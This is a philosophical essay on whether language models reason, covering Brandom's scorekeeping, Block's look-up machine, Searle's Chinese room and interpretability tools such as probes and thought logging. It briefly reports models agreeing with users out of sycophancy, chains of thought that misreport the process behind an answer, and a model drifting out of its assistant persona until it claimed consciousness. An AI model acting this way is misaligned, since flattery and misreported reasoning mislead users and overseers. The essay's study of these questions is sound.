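Interpretationists ask what we have to suppose about a speaker to make sense of her. Another tradition starts from what people can demand of one another. It treats reasoning as a social standing, and a reasoner as someone whom others can hold to what she says. Once the receptionist had mentioned the counting rule, for example, the colleague at the clinic owed the others an answer or a retraction. Someone who merely predicted the colleague's next words, however accurately, would have missed this obligation.

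### Causes and justifications

This tradition's central image, the space of reasons, comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). A parrot might squawk "That's red" whenever someone shows it a red card, and a child might say the same. In both cases the card causes the words, and the parrot may be the more reliable of the two. But the child also knows that the card is coloured, that it isn't green, and that she could be wrong if the lamp is red, and she can defend what she says. Sellars thought that when we call her state knowledge, we place it in a space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says" (quoted in Heinrichs and Knell's *Aliens in the Space of Reasons?*, 2021), rather than describing it further, as a psychologist might.

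A justified remark has causes too, so the two kinds of account are compatible. The colleague's figures for June and July support her claim just as well if she first believed it on a hunch. The test of explanation is therefore easier to pass in one respect, because an explanation can justify a claim without accurately describing how the speaker arrived at it.

### Keeping score

Robert Brandom, a former colleague of Sellars, turned the image into a theory of what happens when people talk. Brandom (2018) summarises the theory in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*. To make a claim is to commit oneself, using one's authority to make oneself responsible. To understand the claim is to know what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it. Each participant in a conversation keeps track of these things for everyone,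 much as a player keeps score in a game.

A speaker who makes a claim is committed to whatever follows from it, whether or not she notices. She is entitled to a claim if she has adequate grounds for it, so she can be committed to something without being entitled to it. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. If someone challenges her entitlement to a claim, she has to defend the claim or withdraw it. If she withdraws it, she also gives up whatever rested on it alone.

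What follows from a claim depends on what else one accepts. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, repeats an example from Brandom. If a berry is a raspberry, "it's red" is a reason to think it's ripe, but if it is a blackberry, the same words are a reason to think it isn't. Two listeners who disagree about which kind of berry it is will therefore take the speaker to be committed to different conclusions.

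Brandom explains knowledge in the same terms. When Bob says that Alice knows it will rain, he attributes a commitment and an entitlement to her, and undertakes the same commitment himself. These three acts correspond to the traditional requirements that she believes it, that she has good grounds, and that it is true. Brandom regards knowledge as social because it depends on the difference between attributing a commitment to someone else and undertaking it oneself.

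### Alice, Bob and the barbecue

In an example from Heinrichs and Knell, Alice says that it will rain this afternoon and defends the claim when Bob doubts it. Bob then tells Carol that they should cancel the barbecue, giving Alice's word as his reason. We can add a withdrawal to their example by supposing that Carol discovers Alice had looked up the forecast for another town of the same name. The last column shows what becomes doubtful if Bob asks a language model with web access instead of Alice.

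| Move | The score when Alice speaks | In doubt when a model speaks |
|---|---|---|
| "It will rain this afternoon." | Alice is committed to rain and to what follows from it. She also licenses Bob to repeat the claim on her authority. | Whether the model has committed itself to anything, and whether it has any authority to lend |
| Bob: "How do you know?" | Alice owes him a reason. | Whether the model owes him one, or just produces one |
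| "The forecast had a satellite picture of rain clouds moving this way." | If Bob accepts this, he counts her as entitled. | Whether the entitlement is the model's. The picture supports the claim whoever cites it. |
| Bob tells Carol to cancel the barbecue. | Bob is now committed too. If Carol objects, he can refer her to Alice. | Whether he can refer her to the model. His own commitments stand. |
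| Carol: "That forecast is for another town." | Alice loses her entitlement, and so does Bob unless he has other evidence. | Whether the model had one to lose. Bob loses his either way. |
| "Then I take it back." | Alice drops the claim and may not rely on it again without new grounds. | Whether the words cancel a commitment, and whose |

A current model can produce every one of Alice's lines, but it is doubtful whether anyone has taken on the obligations that go with them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a program's output can lead its readers to keep score of commitments although the program itself keeps no score. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a model can list what Bob has committed himself to and point out where he contradicts himself. But the paper also requires a scorekeeper to take part in a practice where participants assess one another and answer to one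 another.

If the doubt is justified and the model has no authority to lend, Bob can cite its answer only as he would cite a barometer's reading, on the grounds that the model has usually been right. *Saying More Than They Know*, a 2026 paper on overconfident wording in models, describes the harm done when a claim is stronger than the speaker's grounds for it. Readers draw further conclusions from the claim, and the speaker never has to answer for those conclusions.

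Other work applies Brandom's theory of meaning to models without settling whether they have this standing. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that explaining meaning through inference, rather than through representation of the world, suits how these models work. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses a speaker's wider obligations to measure models. Anyone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France cannot coherently deny that Paris is a city in France. Keeping one's commitments requires this kind of consistency, but a well-built database could have it too. Leighton (2026) complains in *Do LLMs Speak?* that disputes about whether models take part in language conflate questions of meaning and agency. The table suggests why, since we can fill in what follows from "It will rain"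 without deciding whether the model has undertaken any commitment.

### Sophisticated tools

Heinrichs and Knell deny that AI systems undertake anything. They wrote in 2021, mainly about recommendation systems and voice assistants, but also about a program that plays Go and a network that classifies skin lesions. The network, trained on 129,450 images, did as well as 21 dermatologists. Such systems seem to make claims, and people use the results as premises. For example, it sounds normal to say that you expect to like a book because Amazon recommended it.

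A bookseller who recommends a novel can say why and listen to what the customer thought of it. Heinrichs and Knell think recommendation systems are unsettling partly because they don't allow this exchange. They conclude that the systems only appear to be in the space of reasons and are actually sophisticated tools, because the systems cannot undertake commitments or understand themselves as having obligations to anyone. They compare the systems to a dog that barks at a stranger. We may lock the door because of the bark, but we don't hold the dog accountable for a false alarm.

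The complaint that one cannot question the system no longer applies to language models, which will defend a recommendation for as long as someone keeps asking. The claim that machines don't undertake commitments doesn't strictly depend on this complaint, but their inability to answer was the most visible evidence for it. Heinrichs and Knell now need another way to tell that a system isn't undertaking commitments. They admit that perhaps nobody knows which capacity is required, and leave open that future systems may have it.

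Another of their arguments still partly holds. Suppose a diagnostic system reports a disease the doctor had not suspected. She can cite the result as evidence, as she would a thermometer reading, but she cannot check how the system reached it. If the patient asks for reasons, she can offer little beyond the system's past record. With a language model, she would also get reasons, and if she can check them against the patient's tests, she can make the diagnosis on her own responsibility. On Sellars's distinction, it would not matter whether those reasons had produced the model's answer. But if she cannot judge the reasons, she is still relying on an answer she cannot check.

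### Whether playing the game is enough

Marchettoni (2025) answers Heinrichs and Knell's title with his own, *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*. He argues that a neural network's extreme complexity does not prevent a system built on it from being a rational agent. In his view, a system belongs in the space of reasons if it can play Brandom's game, in which speakers give reasons and ask for them. Heinrichs and Knell could accept this and reply that nothing can play the game without undertaking commitments, so the disagreement is about what counts as playing it.

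In a separate essay on Brandom, Marchettoni suggests that we can describe normative attitudes, such as treating someone as committed, in terms of dispositions. If so, a machine with the right dispositions would have those attitudes. Heinrichs and Knell report that Brandom regards Turing's test as quite appropriate, and they suspect that this is because he takes people's attitudes to consist in how they reward and punish one another. They object, correctly, that conversation is often not an exchange of reasons. "Your lecture was fantastic!", for example, may be mere politeness. But this objection does little against a demanding version of the test, such as Turing's oral examination on the sonnet, where the examiner asks for reasons and challenges them.

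Heinrichs and Knell's argument rests more fundamentally on Sellars's claim that facts about knowledge cannot be reduced to facts about behaviour, even if those include how someone would behave in every hypothetical situation. If Sellars is right, no set of dispositions amounts to being committed. But that applies to Alice's dispositions too, and Bob has to judge her by what she says and does. Heinrichs and Knell may reply that behaviour can be evidence of commitment without constituting it. They would still have to explain why similar behaviour from a model is not evidence of commitment.

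### Following a rule and fitting a pattern

A 2026 paper, "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons", tries to give such an explanation. Sambrotta (2026) sets out and extends its argument in a commentary. The argument starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and behaving in a way that fits one. If the rule for "plus" were simply whatever a person regularly does with numbers, she could never make a systematic mistake, because her mistakes would be part of the regularity. Following a rule therefore requires a standard that others can hold her to. According to the paper, training gives models statistical regularities in the use of words, and these can resemble good inference to any degree without being answerable to its rules.

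Training does include correction, though. When developers reward a model for solving mathematics problems, an answer counts as wrong even if the model always gives it. Sambrotta replies that treating someone's performance as wrong means treating them as having taken on a commitment and as open to challenge, which is more than sorting good performances from bad. A factory inspector who rejects a faulty kettle does not treat the kettle this way. The distinction is fair, but it concerns how people treat models, so the statistical nature of the training cannot alone settle which kind of correction models receive. Parents say "You promised!" to a child who barely knows what a promise is, and the child learns partly by being held to it. *If God Looked Into AIs* argues that models can learn inferential rules in this way only to the extent that people hold them accountable for what they produce.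 Relational views of mind go further and make such treatment part of what it is to have a mind.

Sambrotta concedes that chatbots offer reasons, answer challenges and retract claims when prompted. He agrees with the paper that these are simulations of assertion. The paper rejects the idea that a chatbot resembles a young child with a partial grasp of the rules, because the rules a chatbot has grasped are of a different kind, about which words occur together. The paper's view is closer to that of Mallory (2023), who argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe. Sambrotta proposes calling these simulated assertions "degenerate speech acts", which keep the form of an assertion but suspend its obligations. The label fits if models have no obligations, but it gives no further reason to think they have none.

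Muhammad applied Brandom's standard to a conversation with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet. In November 2025 he asked it whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It opposed a ban, arguing that adults should be free to choose and that these products can give lonely people "genuine comfort". He then asked it to reconsider the question in terms such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model agreed that the concerns were serious and called for stronger regulation, but it did not revisit its appeal to free choice, which manipulation would undermine. Finally, he stipulated that long-term studies had found increased social withdrawal and worse mental health. The model said that this would contradict the benefits it had claimed and could make a ban easier to defend, but it never said that its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that it described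 a revision without fully making one.

The last step is weak evidence. Muhammad stipulated the studies, and someone who is asked to suppose a finding can properly give a conditional answer. Alice would owe Bob no retraction if he only said, "Suppose that forecast was for another town." The request to reconsider is stronger evidence, because it tested whether the model would follow up what its own words implied. Muhammad allows that many people would have done no better, but he replies that people belong to a practice in which others can later call them back to what they said and hold them to the revision. He cites Brandom's view that no pattern of moves by a single individual could be enough to give it the standing of a reasoner. If so, a transcript of one model's moves cannot show that the model lacks that standing either.

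### Whose commitment it would be

If a model can owe Bob something, then when he opens the same application on Saturday to complain about the barbecue, we have to ask which entity owes it to him. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask in *Where is the Mind?* which of several entities would have a language model's mental states, if anything does. The same entities are candidates for having its commitments.

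One candidate is the model itself, a design and a set of weights. At any moment it may be defending a tax cut to one user and attacking it to another, so a single score of the model's commitments would be full of incompatible ones. Another candidate is the hardware, but a conversation may pass from a server in New York to one in Texas between messages, and a single chip handles several conversations at once. The model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens, seems a more promising candidate. Beckmann and Butlin call this a virtual instance.

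In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we are talking to quasi-agents, virtual entities that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and are bound to conversation-based memory threads. A thread can outlast a virtual instance. If a service switches models partway through a conversation, one virtual instance ends and another begins, but the thread continues because the new model takes over the conversation so far.

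Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript and the unchanging weights persist, even from one step of a conversation to the next. He calls the lasting partner in conversation an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a network also stores intermediate results as it processes each word, and uses them when computing later words. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the computation at position 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. These links can carry something like an intention. When Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with "grab it", it activated a representation of "rabbit" before it began the line, and this representation guided the words leading up to "rabbit". If a different model took over halfway through the line, it would read the same transcript but compute its own intermediate results, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin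 therefore think that a change of model brings a new mind.

Even if they are right about minds, the thread is a better bearer of commitments. Bob holds Alice to what she said, not to what she was about to say, and the transcript records what was said. Commitments can also pass to a successor. A new finance director must honour contracts the old one signed, and can renegotiate them, although the two share no memories. A new model could take over the old one's score in the same way.

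### Whether a persona could answer for it

A thread may still change character partway through. Researchers have begun to find the internal basis of such changes. Runjin Chen and colleagues extract what they call a persona vector by comparing a model's internal activity when it displays a trait, such as sycophancy, with its activity when it suppresses the trait. Adding activity along the resulting direction brings out the trait. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) stresses that experimenters construct such a vector from one contrast they have chosen, and that Chen and colleagues were not trying to say where one mind ends and another begins.

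Beckmann and Butlin look for a broader structure that might. They draw on a study by Christina Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in internal activity between roles. The main dimension ran from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. In one conversation, questions about the model's own experience gradually moved it away from the assistant end, until it claimed to be conscious. Keeping its activity near the assistant end prevented this.

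If personas form stable regions in this space, a mind might be one stretch of conversation in which a single persona is active. It might instead be whatever produces a given persona in a given model, in which case the same mind would be present in many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin defend both as serious options, but they treat the evidence for stable regions as preliminary.

Personas are poorly suited to hold commitments, even if the regions exist. On the first option, a user who talked the model into another character would release it from everything it had said. We don't release people from their commitments when their character changes. After an iron rod passed through the railway worker Phineas Gage's head in an accident, those who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but his creditors could still have asked him to repay his debts. The new persona also has access to the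 whole conversation, including what the old one claimed.

The second option makes a single speaker responsible for conversations that contradict each other. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. The comparison may make sense of the beliefs, but a person who learns of her earlier claim can reconcile it with her present one. A speaker in two simultaneous conversations normally can't do this, because what it says in one isn't available to it in the other.

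The thread is the remaining candidate, but it is little help to Bob on Saturday if he has started a new conversation. He may then look for a person or company behind the chatbot. If a shop's chatbot promises a refund, we naturally hold the shop to the promise, as if a sales assistant had made it. But Sambrotta notes that in an ordinary conversation, there is often no identifiable party for whom the chatbot speaks. The developer, for example, never claimed that it would rain on the day of Bob's barbecue. Heinrichs and Knell would say that Bob was responsible from the start, since he chose to rely on a tool.

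### What it takes to own a withdrawal

Withdrawing a claim has to change more than one sentence. If Alice says she takes back her forecast but still insists on cancelling the barbecue because of the rain, she hasn't withdrawn it. We can check a model in the same way, and experiments on models changing their answers bear on how well they pass. But even a model that adjusted everything it said for the rest of the conversation might lack something Alice has.

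Memory is one obvious way a model might differ from Alice. Within a conversation, though, a model usually has a better record of what it said than Alice does, and she would not escape a commitment by forgetting it, since Bob could remind her. The difference appears in the next conversation, where a model may well repeat a claim it has withdrawn, because losing an argument does not change its weights. If the colleague at the clinic withdrew her claim on Monday and repeated it to a new audience on Tuesday, we would doubt that she had ever withdrawn it. If the speaker is the model, then, it has not stood by its withdrawal; if the speaker is the conversation thread, it may have, but only until the conversation ends. Saved notes that carry over into new conversations would lengthen the thread, and a user could then hold the system to a claim it withdrew last week.

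Sanctions are harder to apply. When Alice is careless, Bob stops taking her word, so she loses some authority and has a reason to be more careful. Users can stop trusting a model too, and its developers can retrain it. But retraining changes the weights used in future conversations and doesn't affect the finished thread that made the mistaken claim. This matters more if the one who erred has to bear the sanction than if the sanction only has to maintain the standard for everyone, which retraining can do.

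Perhaps a speaker must also have something to lose. Alice can feel embarrassed, and she cares whether Bob trusts her. Yet a traveller who gives a stranger wrong directions and turns back to correct them takes responsibility for what she said, although she will never see him again and would have lost nothing by keeping quiet. She does care about getting it right, and some philosophers will say that only a being with feelings can care in this way. Brandom distinguishes sentience, the awareness that animals share with us, from sapience, the ability to use concepts and give reasons, and he treats whether computers could have sapience without sentience as a question worth investigating. Companies feel nothing and we still hold them to their statements, but they act through people who can lose their jobs or their good name. They therefore don't show that a speaker could be answerable without such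 people behind it.

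## The view that the inner process decides

Interpreters and scorekeepers both judge a speaker by what she says and does. A third view holds that such evidence can never settle whether she reasons, because reasoning is a kind of process, and very different processes can produce the same words. Suppose the colleague at the clinic had been wearing an earpiece through which a friend dictated every sentence. Her explanation would have been just as good and her change of mind just as well timed, but the friend would have done the reasoning.

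An interpretationist can easily answer this case. The colleague would have had nothing to say without the earpiece, so her behavior across a wider range of circumstances would show that the reasoning wasn't hers. The philosopher Ned Block described a harder case, in which a system would behave exactly like a reasoner in any circumstances, although no reasoning goes on inside it.

### Block's look-up machine

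Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, defines psychologism as the claim that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond identically in every possible situation, yet only one of them be intelligent. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others.

Block first gives his opponents the best definition he can. Passing an actual Turing test depends too much on how gullible the judge is. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines, looked for key words and returned stock questions about them. If a user typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it asked what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Even so, Weizenbaum's secretary wanted him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore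 drops the judge and considers the proposal that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A paralysed person still has this capacity, and so does a clever person who pretends to be stupid. The definition also seems to rule out pretenders, because although people can pretend to be in pain, it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

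Block's machine is such an impostor. A large team of programmers considers every conversation that two people could type in an hour, which is a finite number because only finitely many strings of letters can be typed in that time. The team records on tape those in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps because they are what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence. After the user's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, again picks one, and prints its fourth. It can continue this way for the whole hour, whatever the user types.

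The machine satisfies the definition, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. It would also have done well at the clinic, holding firm after the remark about summer and giving way after the remark about the counting rule, because somebody had written down both replies years before. Block compares it to a man who looks like a genius at chess until we find out that he is playing two grandmasters at once and passing each one's moves to the other.

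To answer the suspicion that he is prejudiced against unfamiliar minds, Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Their psychology turns out to work quite differently from ours, as if an engineer had made other choices at every stage. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of process rule out intelligence, and it leaves open how many other kinds would qualify. Similarly, the colleague's friends would accept an unusual brain but think again if a scan revealed a tape of replies recorded by strangers.

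Block also does not think that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its makers. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, what it achieved with them would be its own, much as a child's achievements are not her parents'. He suspects that the look-up machine lacks a certain richness of processing, which may have to do with applying abstract principles, but he admits he cannot say much more about it. His argument provides a clear case of something that does not reason, without explaining what reasoning is.

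### Possible in logic but not in fact

Nobody could build the machine. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a conversation of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. Each position can hold any of the 50,000, so the number of possible strings is

50,000^1,000 = (10^4.699)^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of these strings are gibberish, but discarding those would still leave 10^1,000 even if only ten tokens made sense at each position. Block also describes a version that stores a branching tree, with one reply for each thing the user might say. If the user contributes half of the tokens, the tree must still cover 50,000^500 cases, or about 10^2,349. Block's own rough figure for an hour's test was 10^1,500.

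He replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. The claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly is about a concept, so a coherent counterexample refutes it even if nobody could ever build the machine. He adds that if matter is infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, the tapes might fit inside a head.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how much information space and time can hold and transmit, and found that a memorising machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds. This improved on his earlier estimate, which had relied on the age of the universe. He explains the calculation and its result in a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

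This doesn't affect Block's point about the definition, but it matters to anyone who treats conversation as evidence, since they can ignore explanations that are physically impossible. Anything real that talks sensibly for ten minutes cannot be reading its replies from a complete list. It has to produce an enormous range of replies from a far smaller store, and it can do this only by exploiting what different conversations have in common. Critics of the Turing test say that intelligence requires some condition besides behaviour, and Shieber argues that the test can itself reveal whether a system meets that condition.

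Anyone who makes this kind of defence accepts Block's principle, because they value conversation for what it reveals about the process. Block anticipated this by considering an amended definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without the work growing exponentially as the conversation gets longer. He points out that the new clause is about what happens inside the system, so whoever adds it has become an advocate of psychologism. The two sides then disagree only about how much of the process a conversation can reveal.

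Doing as well as most people in a conversation test probably reveals less than reasoning. Block suggests that a machine with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks like Weizenbaum's might manage it, since most people misread questions, get bored and complain about the test. Such a machine would do worse under an examiner like the one Turing imagined questioning a poet about a sonnet. Block also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a philosopher's body and so types whatever she would type. Its work need not grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer, because it solves the same equations over and over. He thinks that this computer is not doing philosophy either, but this verdict is much less secure. Unlike a tape of stored conversations, the simulation would contain states corresponding to her weighing one consideration against another,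 and changing those states would change what it typed.

Language models are not look-up machines in Block's sense. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains about 10^13 bits, far too few to hold the tape. Millière and Buckner (2026), in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that models memorise some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity to do so and also produce text found nowhere in their training data. The survey takes more seriously the possibility that a model does well on problems close to its training examples by blending them, and fails on problems further away. Sceptics point to cases in which a trivial change to a puzzle makes a model's performance collapse. Blending of this kind, unlike the tape, is physically possible, so counting bits cannot rule it out.

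### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle published a better-known thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe, and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argues that a computer running a program does nothing more than the man does, so running a program is never enough for understanding.

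According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the understanding belongs to the whole made up of him, the rule book and his notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the entire system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But defenders of the reply never claimed that the man would understand. They can say that the memorised rules support a second speaker, whose understanding of Chinese the man can't access. Searle's answer works only if any understanding the man's activity produces must be his own.

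The Chinese room is easy to confuse with the look-up machine because both give good answers by shuffling symbols, but Searle's objection is broader than Block's. Block objects to one kind of program, and a program that worked differently might satisfy him. Searle objects to every program, including one that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain. If Searle is right, no discovery about a language model's computation could show that the model understands, so there is little point in looking. But if Block is right, we need such discoveries to judge whether it does.

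Searle's argument is also more about understanding than reasoning. Suppose the rule book contains rules of logic, and the man uses them to work through, in Chinese, Shanahan's argument about Gilfred and the squirgles. He has no idea what he is writing, but his derivation is valid and he reached the conclusion by following valid rules. Whether this is reasoning depends on whether someone can reason without knowing what they are reasoning about.

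### Logging a system's thoughts

If the process matters, investigators need to describe it in terms relevant to reasoning. Nobody could tell from a complete list of a network's numbers whether it had reached a conclusion for a reason. Chalmers proposes propositional interpretability, which means using facts about a system's computation, and its surroundings where necessary, to work out its propositional attitudes.

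Much existing research looks for concepts, such as a pattern of activity that occurs when a model processes text about cats. Chalmers argues that this is not enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". An investigator has to know how the concepts combine into a proposition and what attitude the system takes to it. Believing that banks often refuse loans to some group of people is very different from having this as a goal, and both differ from supposing it to see what would follow.

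Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, in which a second program would use the facts about a system's computation to print a running list of the system's attitudes. In his example, the log of a chess program might record, in order, the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log is impossible because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endlessly many trivial consequences of it. The log would therefore cover only active judgements or the most important ones.

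He also describes reason logging, which would add links wherever one attitude played a substantial part in producing another. A test of reasoning needs these links. If a model in the colleague's place withdrew her claim because the objection convinced it, the log would show a new belief about the counting rule, linked to a drop in the model's confidence that reminders work. If the model was only agreeing with the user, the log would show the goal of agreeing, linked to the withdrawal, and no change in that confidence.

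No existing method comes close to producing such a log. Probes, which read information from a network's activity, can detect some propositions, such as whether the key is in the chest in a small imaginary world. But a researcher has to train a probe for each proposition, using cases where she knows whether it is true, so she learns nothing about thoughts she did not anticipate. Recent work partly overcomes this limit by detecting names and countries separately and then detecting which belong together, so one set of probes can find that Greg lives in Italy and that somebody else lives in France. Chalmers also sees no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals. Probes have been unreliable even for beliefs. Millière and Buckner report an experiment in which probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, apparently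 because they had learned to recognise something that usually accompanies truth, such as simple positive phrasing.

Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the first one's activity using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers then look at what makes each unit active. In 2024 a team applied one with 34 million units to Claude 3 Sonnet, and just under half of the units seemed to have an intelligible meaning, although Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the team amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Chalmers considers the method an impressive way to find concepts nobody had listed in advance. But as his example about killing illustrates, a list of active concepts doesn't show how they combine or what attitude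 the system takes to the result. Some units may not even represent concepts. One was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a system can flatter someone without thinking about flattery.

Chains of thought, by contrast, already consist of sentences and may state goals and probabilities, so an accurate one would itself be a thought log. Chalmers's main reservation is that they often misreport the process that led to the answer. They can also leave out important attitudes, and they are little help with systems that don't use them to reason.

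A perfect log might not settle whether a system reasons. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows the log to record generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat has when it represents one temperature and aims at another. Someone who thinks that reasoning requires real beliefs could accept every entry and still deny that the system had reasoned. But she could at least tell from the links between entries whether the system had gone from grounds to conclusions or had produced the two without connecting them.

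### Whether the evidence can single out a process

Babic and Wilson doubt that anyone can recover a large model's workings, arguing that the available evidence always fits too many possible accounts of them. One rule that fits everything they stipulate about Henry, their rejected applicant, multiplies the grade average by 1,000, adds the test score, and admits everyone who reaches 5,100. Henry's average of 3.7 and test score of 1200 give him 4,900, so he would have got in with another 200 points on the test or 0.2 on the average.

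A table that listed the decision for every combination would fit equally well. If test scores run from 400 to 1600 in tens and averages from 0 to 4 in hundredths, it would need 121 × 401 = 48,521 entries, which a computer could easily store. This is a version of Block's machine small enough to build. We could not work out from the results whether the system was adding or looking up, however many imaginary applicants we tested. Babic and Wilson make the general point that any pattern of inputs and outputs, including what the outputs would have been for other inputs, is compatible with indefinitely many incompatible architectures.

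They also object, for a different reason, to methods that fit a simple model to a complicated one and study the simple one. A simple model that matched the original everywhere would be just as hard to understand, and one that doesn't is a different model. They compare this to explaining a student's lateness by saying that her absence is consistent with her having slept in, when it is also consistent with her being stuck in traffic. They count probing among these methods, because a probe is a simple model that a researcher fits to a network's layers. The criticism is fair if the researcher only fits the probe, since the network may not use what the probe finds.

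A few interventions on internal states can show whether the admissions system adds or uses a table, which no amount of questioning could. Suppose we open the system while it is processing Henry's application and find the number 4,900 stored there. We change it to 5,100, leave his grades alone, and the system admits him. We do the same for other applicants, and adding 200 admits exactly those who were within 200 of the threshold. We would expect this if the system adds. If it used a table, no single number would play this role, and editing an entry would change the decision for only one combination of grades and scores.

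Researchers use the same reasoning on neural networks. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with the hypothesis that a model keeps track of whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", it should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. A researcher first trains a probe to read singular or plural from the model's activity. She then removes this information, leaving everything else as intact as she can, and checks whether the model starts to get its verbs wrong. She can also study the mistakes the model makes without intervention. If it writes a plural verb after a singular subject and the probe reads "plural", she shifts the activity towards "singular". If this corrects the verb, she has some evidence that the model made the mistake because it had misrepresented the subject. The best-known experiment of this kind used a network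 trained on moves from the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal record of a square, its next move usually suited the altered board.

A weaker version of the objection still holds. The results of any finite set of interventions will fit more than one hypothesis, and an intervention may push a network into a state that it would never reach on its own. A network's inner workings also rarely match a neat hypothesis exactly. Later work on the Othello network suggested that it had learned many local rules, some of them conflicting, that together gave good results. Someone who stopped after finding the network's record of the board might have thought its method more orderly than it was. But evidence in biology also fits more than one hypothesis, and biologists still find out how organs work.

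Showing that a machine reasons also takes less evidence than answering Babic and Wilson's question, which was whether a machine's architecture resembles that of conscious animals. Answering that would require knowing a good deal about the architecture, whereas Block's argument requires us only to rule out processes that would disqualify a system. We can find out that the admissions system is not consulting a table without finding out the order in which it adds. Babic and Wilson's conclusion is right about questions put to a system from outside and about probes used on their own, but it is too strong for methods that change what happens inside the system. In practice, these methods are limited because someone has to think of a hypothesis before testing it, and nobody has thought of more than a small fraction of the hypotheses that a model with billions of parameters would require.

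### What investigators would be looking for

We can't tell how a language model performs a task just from knowing that it was trained on that task. A model trained to predict the next token might have become good at predicting the answers to sums by learning to add. Some people still think that investigating the inner process is unnecessary, because a model trained to predict does nothing but predict. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. It also ignores the later stages of training.

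There is less agreement on which inner processes would count as reasoning. Paul Boghossian holds that a person infers something only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. On his view, if taking premises to support a conclusion is an attitude, then models can reason only if they have attitudes, which is disputed. Many philosophers and psychologists consider Boghossian's condition too demanding, because it would exclude most animals and much of what people work out without noticing.

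Nicholas Shea draws a distinction that investigators can apply more directly. Some steps depend on the particular content involved, as when "Curiosity killed the" leads to "cat". Others follow a procedure that works the same way whatever the content, as when someone infers *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". Every step Block's machine takes is of the first kind, so Shea's distinction partly identifies what the machine lacks. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum also require the procedure to follow a logical rule and operate on representations with parts, like the words in a sentence. Buckner is less strict and would count flexible procedures that work on something like a mental map.

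A network trained on short computer programs seems to meet Shea's standard. It had to trace values through chains of assignments, such as *x* = 5, *y* = *x*, *z* = *y*, and output the value of *z*. By intervening on its activity, researchers found a mechanism that followed the chain whatever the variable names and numbers were. The network first learned shortcuts that worked only for some programs and acquired the general method later. It is less clear how far this finding extends to models trained on ordinary text. Researchers have found a general mechanism for syllogisms in some of these models, but what the model has learned about the world can override it, much as people tend to accept a bad argument when its conclusion is believable.

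Millière and Buckner conclude that the case for reasoning in language models remains tenuous on demanding accounts like Boghossian's. On less demanding accounts, they find increasing evidence that networks of this type can reason in principle, though perhaps not in practice. Whether a model reasons may also vary from one reply to the next. Most adults recall from school that 7 times 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 times 24. A model could likewise recall one answer and derive another in the same conversation, and the two might look equally well reasoned.

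## The view that human-like output is no evidence in a system trained to produce it

A more common objection than Block's concerns how a machine learned to talk rather than what happens inside it. Language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they would produce human-like text whether or not they had anything like a human mind. On this view, the text is little or no evidence that they have one.

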